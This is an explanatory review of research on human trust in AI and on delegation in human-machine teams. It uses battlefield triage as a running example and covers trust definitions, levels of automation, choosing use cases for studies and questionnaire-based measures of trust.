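# Modelling human trust in AI to inform delegation in human-machine teams

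## What trust and delegation mean in a human-machine team

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Such teams work in fields such as defence, health care and industry. Someone must decide which tasks and decisions to give the machine, and the people's trust in the machine affects that choice. Researchers study this connection by building trust models, which are formal rules that use observable data to estimate a person's trust or the chance that the person will hand over a decision.

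The word "team" implies more than the use of a tool. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership that works through interaction and communication. It distinguishes automation, which depends on external control, from autonomy, in which a system operates without human intervention. Human partners must rely more on trust as a system becomes more autonomous.

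### The basic terms

Suppose a military medic reaches the site of an explosion and finds twenty casualties. She cannot treat them all at once, so someone has to decide the order of treatment, which is called triage. She carries a tablet with an AI system that receives pulse and breathing rates from sensors and can rank the casualties by urgency. She could rank them herself, ask the system for a ranking and accept or change it after review, or let the system set the order and start with the casualty it ranks first.

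A user's trust in a system is their willingness to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. The system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify that trust, such as competence at recognising internal bleeding and adherence to its instructions. Trust and trustworthiness may not match, since a user may trust a system that misses half the bleeds or refuse to trust one that misses none.

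Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system in charge. Suppose a medic uses an AI system to rank casualties for treatment. She adopts a suggestion if she reads the ranking and then follows it, and she delegates if she hands over the ranking before seeing what the system will do. When she adopts a suggestion, she can still catch an error in the particular case, such as a man at the bottom of the list who is visibly losing blood. Delegation gives up that chance, so it depends on what she knows or assumes about the system in general. A medic who accepts nine rankings out of ten after looking at them might still refuse to delegate the ranking.

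### Trust as a willingness and trust as an attitude

Two definitions of trust dominate the research, and they define different things. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust between people who work together in organisations as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts them, and it holds whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

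Mayer and colleagues traced this willingness to three qualities that one person perceives in another:

- ability, meaning skills and competence within a specific domain;
- benevolence, meaning a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it;
- integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

They also included a general propensity to trust, which differs from person to person and matters most before any information about the other party is available. Because ability is specific to a domain, they held that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it names a task. For example, a medic may trust an AI to rank casualties by blood loss but not by burns.

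Mayer and colleagues also separated the willingness to take a risk from taking it, since only the action exposes a person to loss. They proposed that a person takes the risk when *T* > *R*, where *T* is the person's level of trust and *R* is the level of risk they perceive in the situation. *R* covers likely gains and losses that do not depend on the particular partner. The same medic, with the same trust in the system, could therefore let it set the order in a training exercise but keep that decision after a real explosion. *T* and *R* share no unit of measurement, so the rule shows how each influences the decision but cannot be used to calculate it.

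The definition fits machines imperfectly because Mayer and colleagues restricted it to partners whom the trusting person sees as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Benevolence is the hardest of the three qualities to apply to machines, because it is unclear what it would mean for a ranking algorithm to have goodwill towards a medic.

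In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in an uncertain situation in which she is vulnerable. They replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended). Purpose serves the same role as benevolence but doesn't attribute a motive to the machine, since the intention belongs to the designer.

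They describe trust as part of a sequence in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. This explains why an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. People can also rely on someone or something they distrust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A medic under orders to use the ranking system would likewise rely on it without trusting it, and an observer who looked only at her actions would wrongly conclude that she trusted it.

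However, a person can hold a trusting attitude without acting on it. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but then takes her usual road. The paper reconciles the two definitions by renaming what Lee and See call trust "perceived trustworthiness". A person weighs this against perceived risk to arrive at trust in Mayer's sense, the willingness to depend. This arrangement is more useful for studying delegation because willingness immediately precedes the act, and the attitude is treated as one cause of that willingness.

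Both definitions largely leave out the rest of the organisation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US scientific academies, criticises research that reduces trust to whether a person relies on a machine or complies with it. Such research neglects how trust develops over many interactions and how team members negotiate their goals. The report also points out that people may distrust even a system that performs well, because it acts on information they cannot see. A ranking that takes account of an incoming helicopter will look wrong to a medic who knows only about the wounded in front of her. The idea of a team depends on a shared goal, but here the medic's goal and the system's have diverged, so someone needs to check that the goal is in fact shared.

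### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in another review titled *Trust in automation*, asked why trust in automation varies so much. They reviewed 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and sorted the variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to depend on automation. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system, including past experience with it. According to the summary of this framework in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017), characteristics of the person or group, such as age and culture, influence dispositional trust, while the type of task and its context influence situational trust.

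The medic's general readiness to use machines is dispositional, the effect of nearby gunfire is situational, and her memory of the system's rankings in the last exercise belongs to learned trust. This split helps modellers because each layer needs different data and changes at a different speed. However, it does not explain how the layers combine into a decision, and its evidence ends in 2013 and comes from systems far simpler than current AI.

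A trusting disposition differs from gullibility. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a matter for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

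### DARPA's narrower notion

In the Moment is a research programme on battlefield triage run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust for this work as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithmic system. Researchers in the programme look for the basis of that trust in human characteristics that developers could encode in an algorithm, such as risk tolerance, rule following and values, whereas engineers usually look to technical performance, such as error rates.

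*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which presents a set of triage scenarios for testing AI systems, describes triage as a field "where there is often no right answer". Two experienced medics may agree on every medical fact and still rank the casualties differently because one of them accepts more risk. A measurable preference or style of this kind is called a decision-making attribute. When experts disagree in this way, few choices can be counted as errors, so a medic may care less about a system's error rate than about whether it would choose as she would.

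The notion has roots in older work. Mayer and colleagues expected an employee to see more benevolence in a new supervisor whose attitudes and preferences resemble her own, and Lee and See include value congruence under purpose. But DARPA's definition gives competence less emphasis, and an AI that shares all of a medic's priorities can still misread a pulse. The definition also ties trust so closely to delegation that a handover is not independent evidence that trust caused it. Testing that causal claim requires measuring willingness to delegate separately from the act of delegating.

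### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Calibrated trust matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. They write that overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not, and that undertrust can lead to disuse, in which people reject capable automation.

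Operators have trusted automation both too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Raising trust would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship, so more trust is not a goal in itself. If a triage system is unreliable, the best result of training could well be that a medic trusts it less.

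Besides a correct average level of trust, Lee and See require resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A medic whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A medic whose trust is highly specific would trust the ranking for bleeding but doubt it for head injuries, and would trust it less once smoke began to interfere with the sensors.

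Even well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a better result. The National Academies committee cites conflicting experiments. One explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine have highly correlated strengths and weaknesses. For example, if the medic and the system would misjudge the same three casualties, it matters little which of them does the sorting.

### How engineers divided the work before trust entered

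Researchers were asking how to divide work between people and machines before they studied trust in automation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his co-workers listed what each does better. They rated people better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at fast, forceful and repetitive work. The list suggests giving each function to whichever side performs it better, regardless of whether the operator is willing to hand it over.

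In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the computer gives no help, and at the highest it decides everything and acts without regard to the human. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens observed that a single system can operate at different levels for different functions. They distinguished four functions, which the medic's case can illustrate.

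| Function | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The medic takes each pulse by hand | Sensors measure every casualty continuously |
| Analysing information | The medic judges severity from the readings | The system estimates each casualty's chance of survival |
| Selecting a decision | The medic sets the order of treatment | The system sets the order |
| Carrying out the action | The medic directs the stretcher teams | The system sends its orders straight to the teams |

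A designer could automate the first two rows fully and leave the others to the medic. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each design chiefly by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They ranked the criteria this way because they believed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A medic who no longer sorts casualties may lose her overview of the scene and, after a year, her practice in sorting. Including complacency among the criteria made the operator's state of mind a factor in deciding which tasks to automate.

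### In, on and off the loop

Military and engineering writers often group these levels into three arrangements. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until someone approves. With a person on the loop, the system acts on its own while someone watches and can step in. With a person off the loop, the system decides and acts without anyone approving or supervising each decision. On the ten-level scale, level five requires approval and level six gives the human a limited time to veto, so the line between "in" and "on" falls roughly between them.

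Published designs for AI triage tend to leave the final decision to a person. In the disaster-relief example in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024), a human operator makes that decision after receiving the AI's predictions and its assessment of its own reliability. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) likewise describes plans to keep its casualty-assessment system a supportive tool for expert responders. Because medics using either design adopt or reject suggestions rather than delegate the final decision, data from such systems would provide little evidence of how the same medics would behave if they could let the AI decide the order of treatment.

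Supervision blurs the boundary. A medic on the loop has delegated the ranking of casualties but can take it back. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk, so a medic who checks every ranking has handed over less than her formal role suggests. If she has twenty casualties and no time to check, she is off the loop in practice.

### Whether a person will delegate, and whether they should

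Trust models invite a confusion between two questions. Whether a person will delegate is a question about behaviour. A model answers it with a probability, *P*(delegate | person, system, situation), and researchers can test the answer by watching what people do. Whether the person should delegate depends on consequences. In its simplest form the test compares two expected outcomes, and delegation is justified if

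*E*[outcome | the system decides] > *E*[outcome | the person decides].

The person's trust appears nowhere in this comparison, except where it changes the outcome, for instance because a distrustful medic wastes time on checks.

Wisniewski and colleagues base their account of appropriate trust on this separation. The real prospects with and without the AI determine whether a person should use it, and the person's behaviour shows whether they do. When the two match, the person's trust or distrust is appropriate, but people may also use the AI when they should not or fail to use it when they should. Calibration alone does not prevent these errors, because a medic may judge the system's trustworthiness correctly and still delegate wrongly if she underrates her own skill at sorting.

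The comparison must also include the human's other tasks. The National Academies committee notes that relying on an AI can be right even when it performs a task worse than a human would, if that frees the human for something more important. Delegating the ranking to a slightly less accurate AI may save lives if it lets the medic spend the first five minutes stopping a haemorrhage.

The difficulty is greatest in the decisions that interest DARPA. When experts disagree about the right order of treatment, they may also disagree about how to score the outcome, and then they have no agreed value for either side of the inequality. Researchers can still predict whether a medic will delegate, but to determine whether she should, they must first choose whose values to use in scoring the outcome.

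Findings about what people prefer help predict how they will delegate, which may differ from how they should. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019) reports a survey on 100 tasks that considered motivation, difficulty, risk and trust as possible influences on delegation. Respondents showed little wish for full AI control and strongly preferred arrangements in which humans lead. Of the four factors, trust correlated most closely with their preferences. These preferences may have changed since 2019. Even a current and perfectly accurate model of them would reproduce people's overtrust along with their good judgement. An organisation that used such a model to assign tasks would give the most authority to the systems people trust most, whether or not that trust was warranted.

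## Choosing a decision to study

A trust model describes how people behave in a particular kind of decision, so researchers have to choose that decision before they collect data. A medic who can let a ranking system set the order of treatment is a promising use case, but only if she could also set it herself and a bad choice has consequences.

### What a use case must offer

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) sets out requirements for experiments on trust in machines. Participants need a task with measurable performance, a risk they know about and a choice about whether to rely on the machine. If the experiment tests an intervention, such as an explanation of the machine's output, researchers must also vary how trustworthy the machine is. A trust model also needs that variation, and repeated choices by the same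 person.

A participant has a real choice only if she can keep the task and do it herself, so a medic under orders to use the system would not have one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view in which people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. On that view, a medic may hand over the ranking because she doubts her own skill, even if she trusts the system only moderately. Researchers therefore need to know how well participants do alone and how well they expect to do. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found only ten that measured participants' confidence in their own ability.

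A choice counts as delegation only if it also comes before the machine's answer appears. Miller withholds the answers during the test phase for this reason. In 46 of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, participants saw a recommendation and then decided whether to follow it, which is adoption. The review covered only experiments in which a person makes the final decision, so this count does not show how rare delegation studies are. Terminology also varies. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* counts accepting a proposed answer or a code suggestion as delegation, so reusing data from such a study requires checking which act it recorded.

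The decision must also carry some risk. Under Mayer and colleagues' rule *T* > *R*, even slight trust is enough when the perceived risk *R* is close to zero, so people with very different levels of trust will all delegate the task. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) holds that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness. It recommends use cases that expose the user to risk and demand considerable effort. Effort matters because people have little reason to delegate a task they can finish in two seconds.

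The machine's performance has to vary, because blind trust and well-founded trust look the same when a system is always right. Researchers can add random noise to its answers or select cases they know it gets wrong. But Vereschak and colleagues report that earlier studies put the minimum accuracy for studying trust at about 60% to 70%, below which an experiment is more likely to capture distrust. They expect the minimum to depend on the field and consider 80% too low for medicine.

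Rare decisions, such as whether to evacuate a hospital, are hard to model without simulation because they give the researcher too few observations. For example, a medic's decision to delegate one case to an AI does not show whether she would delegate an easier case or delegate again after the AI made a mistake.

Finally, someone must be able to judge the outcomes. The timing of feedback matters because people can only adjust their trust to results they have seen. Participants received feedback immediately in 39 of the studies in the review, after a block of decisions in four, after a day in one and over several weeks in one. Doctors often wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked, so a model fitted to immediate feedback may overstate how quickly they correct their trust.

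### Decisions with and without a right answer

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can compare trust with accuracy. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), 300 online volunteers judged 20 cases alone. Most then judged another 20 with an AI's help, while a control group continued without it. Because each case had a known answer, the first 20 gave an estimate of each person's unaided accuracy. Researchers can compare that estimate with the AI's accuracy to determine whether a person should have relied on the AI, and then check whether they did.

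This method fails when experts disagree. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the announcement that opened the agency's triage programme, points out that developers usually build and test AI on data with agreed right answers. What it calls difficult domains have no agreed right answers, so an accuracy score cannot be the basis for trust in them.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, who worked within that programme, contrast the two kinds of decision on five points in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025).

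| Simple decision | Complex decision |
|---|---|
| People can identify a single correct answer | No single correct answer exists |
| The choice depends less on who decides | The decision-maker's own attributes influence the choice |
| Stakes are low and there is ample time | Stakes are high and time is short |
| Information is stable, well defined and complete | Information is changing and uncertain |
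| People rely little on external decision aids | People need to trust decision aids |

These differences do not always occur together. A doctor checking a scan for a skull fracture may have little time and a life at stake, but the question has a correct answer. A family choosing a holiday has no correct answer and little to lose. If an experiment compared a simple decision with a complex one, it would change five conditions at once, and researchers could not tell which of them affected delegation. For modelling trust, the first row matters most because it determines whether accuracy can be used as a measure. The last row is supposed to follow from the other four, which a study of trust should test rather than assume.

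When a decision has no right answer, a person choosing whether to delegate it also judges the machine's priorities. In an example from Cohn and colleagues, a medic who prioritizes saving the most lives may treat several moderately injured patients before one severely wounded patient, while another medic would do the reverse. Either medic could refuse to delegate because the system's priorities differ from their own or because it makes medical errors. To separate these reasons, researchers must hold the system's competence constant while varying its priorities.

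Judging outcomes is harder in these cases but still partly possible. Cohn and colleagues argue that official medical guidance should limit how far a system adapts to its user. Such guidance rules out some choices without ranking the rest, so researchers could use it to identify clearly wrong handovers but not the best ones.

### Testing three candidates

In August 2025 DARPA published a research topic for small businesses, *SBIR: Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making* (HR0011SB20254-10), on decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted decision-makers disagree. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* lists five preferred criteria for a domain: high stakes, limited information, a fast pace, high uncertainty and frequent disagreement among experts. It lists battlefield triage as a key use case and cyber defence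 as a recent addition to the programme, and excludes AI that performs tasks with a clear right or wrong answer.

The table applies these criteria to triage, cyber defence and quiz answering. The last two rows add requirements that are not on DARPA's list. In the cyber example, an analyst suspects an intruder and must decide whether to disconnect a server that her organisation needs.

| Criterion | Battlefield triage | Cyber defence | Quiz answering |
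|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Yes, lives | Yes, data and essential services | Only what researchers add, such as a bonus |
| Limited information | Yes, some injuries are invisible | Yes, intruders hide their traces | Depends on the question |
| Fast pace | Yes | Often, though some intrusions last for months | Only with a timer |
| High uncertainty | Yes | Yes | For the participant, but the answer is fixed |
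| Expert disagreement | Yes, over whom to treat first | Yes, over how much disruption to accept | Little |
| Repeated choices | Mostly in simulation | Yes, alerts arrive often | Yes, dozens in an hour |
| Way to judge outcomes | Partial | Partial and often late | Answer key |

Quiz answering fails DARPA's test but is the easiest of the three to study. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes a related task in which people answer questions about a video, for example by finding a particular moment or putting the steps it explains in order. Participants could ask an AI to find the relevant passage or draft an answer, but would remain responsible for what they submit, and the interface would record each transfer of control. This task suits research on whether trust follows accuracy, but it cannot show whether a medic would delegate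 to a system that shares her priorities, because the answer to a factual question depends little on priorities.

Cyber defence may let researchers study the delegation of both factual questions and value judgements in one setting. An investigation may later establish whether an intruder was present, but how much disruption is acceptable is a matter of judgement. An analyst could delegate detection to an AI but keep the decision to disconnect a server, and a study that recorded the two as a single handover would miss this.

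### How realistic the setting should be

A text vignette, a short written scenario followed by a question, is cheap and lets researchers change one detail at a time. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) gave each participant one vignette with lower stakes and one with higher stakes, and varied other features at random, such as whether a human or an AI made the decision. Participants then rated the process. The results show how stakes in a story affect opinions, but the consequences did not affect the participants.

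Even the stakes in a story are hard to isolate. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, the survey of 100 tasks, respondents were more willing to delegate diagnosis and treatment for flu than for cancer. But they also saw the flu tasks as easier and had more trust in the machine's ability, so the stakes may explain only part of the difference.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cautions that stated preferences may not match what people do in real time, so it observes choices during a live task. Surveys are still useful for finding decisions to study, because they can reveal which tasks people would consider handing over at all. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that in most earlier work, researchers selected the tasks and the AI only assisted. Its survey asks about activities in everyday life and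 work, and compares trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both.

Virtual reality can add noise, movement and time pressure without endangering anyone. According to its current description of In the Moment, DARPA plans to use virtual reality to reproduce the pressures of real decisions. The aim is psychological fidelity, which means that a scenario engages the same mental processes and stresses as the real decision. In the 2022 announcement, DARPA suggested achieving this through time pressure, control over what participants know and a limited set of choices. None of these requires a headset, so a written scenario with a countdown could have more psychological fidelity than a detailed virtual battlefield with no time limit.

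Cohn and colleagues used both text and virtual reality in a study of 32 practitioners but did not report how the two compared. They found that participants often lacked the clarity to apply their own strategies with confidence. For the next study, they shifted their aim from "immersive" to "salient" scenarios and displayed a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries to make the trade-off easier to see. They also changed the number of questions and the information about the options that the system had rejected, so the later results do not isolate the effect of the severity scores. Making a trade-off salient can also make a scenario less realistic, since a real medic may have to discover the trade-off herself.

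People may not find virtual danger convincing. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. They recommend checking how engaged participants are whenever the consequences are virtual.

Field studies involve real consequences but give researchers less control. Researchers cannot make a triage system worse on purpose while it is ranking real casualties, and Miller argues that without such manipulation a study cannot measure whether an intervention improves trust. A field study also reveals only the result of the choice someone made, so researchers can only estimate the outcome of the other choice. Cohn and colleagues list deployment in live operations as future work. Until someone does it, it is a hypothesis that findings from simulated triage apply on the battlefield.

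### Who should take part

Vereschak and colleagues found that 49 of the 83 papers they reviewed used participants with no experience of either the system or the task. Such participants are easy to recruit online. Participants in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) received $4.50 for a study of about 14 minutes, in which they rated a technician, an AI assistant and the pair as a team. A study like this can show how the public judges AI-supported experts, but it provides little evidence about how the experts would delegate.

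A civilian volunteer in a triage experiment may have no settled view on whom to treat first and may not recognise a bad ranking. She might therefore hand over the task because she does not understand triage rather than because she trusts the machine. Practitioners avoid this problem, but they are harder to recruit, and habits from one service or hospital may affect their answers. DARPA told applicants that it prefers military personnel but will accept comparable civilians if recruitment proves difficult.

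Participants should resemble the people who will eventually decide whether to delegate, and those people are not always experts. The future uses in the 2022 announcement include a triage system for soldiers with limited medical training and a system that matches the commander of a combat hospital. A study for the first use should recruit people with limited medical training, while a study for the second needs senior surgeons.

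### A checklist for choosing a use case

Before building anything, a research team should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Can participants keep the task, and do they choose before seeing the machine's answer?
- Do they lose something by delegating to a bad system, and also by refusing a good one?
- Does the machine's competence, or its priorities, vary in a way that the researchers control or can measure?
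- Will each participant face the choice often enough to reveal a pattern?
- Is there a right answer, or have the researchers stated whose values they will use to judge the outcome?
- Do the participants and the setting resemble those to which the conclusions will apply?

The most common error is probably choosing a scenario in which participants risk nothing by delegating. Participants had nothing at stake in twelve of the studies reviewed by Vereschak and colleagues, and only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies used real outcomes such as money or lost time. A participant paid a flat fee can delegate every question and finish early, which would be modelled as complete trust.

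A bonus for correct answers can fix this in a quiz. Suppose each correct answer earns 20 cents and a participant is right 60% of the time, so she can expect 12 cents per question. Delegating to a system that is right 80% of the time raises this to 16 cents, and delegating to one that is right 40% of the time lowers it to 8. The bonus therefore gives her a reason to distinguish between the systems. Miller considers small bonuses enough to measure trust but warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions.

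Triage has no correct answer, so researchers cannot base a bonus on getting it right. They could instead let the system's choices affect the rest of the exercise, so that a medic who delegates one casualty to the system has to treat the next with whatever supplies are left.

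## Measuring trust

A bonus or a loss gives participants a reason to care about delegating, but it doesn't measure how much they trust the system. Trust is a state of mind, so researchers infer it from what people report, how they behave or how their bodies respond. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts thirty measures into these three groups and recommends pairing behavioural measures with a questionnaire, because behaviour also depends on workload and risk.

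A measure needs to be reliable, meaning its results are consistent, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) treats validity as the main criterion. If a medic answers ten questions about a triage system's accuracy, her answers may be consistent, but they show only that she considers the system accurate, and she may still be unwilling to depend on it.

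Kohn and colleagues found that many questionnaires combine several elements of Mayer's model, such as a person's propensity to trust and their view of a system's trustworthiness, into a single "trust" score. A study of delegation should therefore include at least one direct question about willingness, such as how likely the medic is to hand over the next ranking.

### The twelve-item scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most widely used trust questionnaire, known as the Trust in Automation Scale or the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, among other names. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and drew twelve statements from the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust, for example that the system deceives or that its actions will cause harm.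 The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable or that the respondent feels confident in it. Researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all twelve to get a single score.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the scale works for current AI. In their first study, 270 US adults each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The system had performed well in some descriptions and badly in others. For example, the assistant that performed badly had recommended a plan with bad reception and too little data. Average trust in the diagnosis app was 4.66 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly, and the differences for the other two systems were also large. The scale's reliability was 0.94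 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different items agree and has a maximum of 1.

Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system, even after McGrath and colleagues accounted for age, gender, education, general propensity to trust and the system's performance. But participants were imagining what they would do, and the intention questions were about following a recommendation, so the result is only weak evidence of who would delegate.

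The same study included a six-item questionnaire on people's propensity to trust machines. Scores on this questionnaire correlated with trust in the well-performing systems, with coefficients between 0.41 and 0.67, but the tendency to trust other people did not correlate significantly. Researchers who want to measure dispositional trust before a medic has used a system should therefore ask about trust in machines rather than trust in people.

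The scale's wording is older than current AI, and some items are ambiguous when applied to it. A medic might take the item about security to mean that the system protects patient data, or that it keeps her safe. Another item measures familiarity, but she could be familiar with a system because she has often seen it fail. Vereschak and colleagues estimated that in more than half of publications, researchers modify an established trust questionnaire to fit their study. Even replacing "the system" with "the AI" may change people's answers, so researchers should retest the scale after rewording it, but they rarely do.

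Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that the scale is biased towards positive ratings. A possible cause is the fixed order, which puts all the distrust items first. Researchers can check this by giving half the participants the trust items first. The bias matters most when someone interprets a score on its own, for example by treating anything above 5 as sufficient trust. It matters less when someone compares two systems, provided it raises both scores by about the same amount.

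### Whether trust and distrust are one dimension

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Later studies have not found a correlation this strong. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports that Spain and colleagues compared a one-factor with a two-factor model of the scale in 2008 and found evidence for two related factors. A factor is an underlying quality that would explain why people's answers to a group of items rise and fall together.

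*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 1,485 US participants. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000, and the bad vehicle appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. The one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly. The two-factor model fitted better but missed one of the standards the researchers had set, with an approximation error of 0.103 instead of below 0.06. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70.

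Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the five distrust items without reversing them and averaging the seven trust items separately. In their data, the two scores had reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.94. A single score can hide important differences. In an invented example, one medic has never used the triage system and averages 2.0 on the trust items and 1.0 on the distrust items. Another trusts it for bleeding but has seen it misjudge head injuries, and she averages 5.0 and 5.2. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all twelve gives both medics a score of 4.08, even though the first needs experience with the system and the second needs a better way of handling head injuries.

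The two factors may partly reflect how the items are worded. People sometimes overlook or misunderstand negative statements, and this alone can make the negative items cluster together. Scharowski and colleagues accept that their data do not rule this out. The same ambiguity appears in a national survey in China described in *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026). Two items in its six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust technology were meant to measure belief in the technology's competence, one worded positively and the other expressing wariness. Answers to the two items showed very little agreement, even after reverse-coding. Either the negative wording confused people, or wariness is more than a low opinion of competence.

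There is also a theoretical reason to separate them. The National Academies committee suggests, as a working hypothesis, that active suspicion may be a different mode of thinking from looking for reasons to trust. For instance, a medic who suspects that an enemy has hacked her system might stop caring about its past accuracy.

A scale can have a high alpha even when it has more than one factor. McGrath and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.94 for the combined score, but their factor analysis of the same answers pointed to two factors. Some researchers still combine the items. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* used another older questionnaire on trust in computers, reversed its three items on risk and caution, and reported one total with an alpha of 0.87. Reporting both scores is safer, because readers can combine them but cannot recover them from a single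 total.

### Repeated ratings during a task

Researchers usually give the twelve-item scale only at the end of a block or of the whole task, because it takes too long to repeat. They can therefore miss most of the changes in trust during the task. If a medic's trust falls from 6 to 2 after a bad ranking and recovers to 6 by the end, she gets the same final score as a medic who stayed at 6 throughout. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal to plot frequent ratings over time and measure the area under this trust curve. This would give the two medics different scores.

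The simplest repeated measure is one question about how much the person trusts the system right now. In 1994, Lee and Moray paired such a question with another about the person's confidence in doing the task by hand. The pair suits research on delegation because people may weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves before they hand over a task.

An even shorter method is to let people indicate whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. This barely interrupts them, but it records only changes. Two medics might both report a decrease after an error, even though one went from complete trust to slight doubt and the other gave up on the system.

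Researchers can't calculate internal consistency for a single question, so its reliability is harder to establish. It may still be useful. Kohn and colleagues cite research on mental workload in which one question was as accurate as a much longer survey, but they call for the same test with trust. Until that is done, they recommend taking the question from a validated scale rather than inventing it.

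Pausing a task for a questionnaire can reduce performance, and asking about the AI can alter later answers. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), 192 participants looked at images that a simulated AI had labelled. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future. The group that had judged the advice reported more willingness to delegate, although the AI's accuracy of only 48% hardly justified it.

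That experiment tested a judgement about advice rather than a trust rating, so it is only a reason to suspect that repeated trust questions have a similar effect. Researchers can test this by asking one group of participants for ratings throughout the task and another only at the end, then comparing the final scores. They can also ask for ratings during natural pauses, such as between two groups of casualties.

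### Shorter and more specific questionnaires

As a compromise between a single question and the twelve-item scale, McGrath and colleagues selected three items from the scale and tested them in two further studies. The short version predicted people's intentions to rely on AI recommendations similarly to the full scale. It makes repeated measurement more practical, but with only three items it is hard to score trust and distrust separately.

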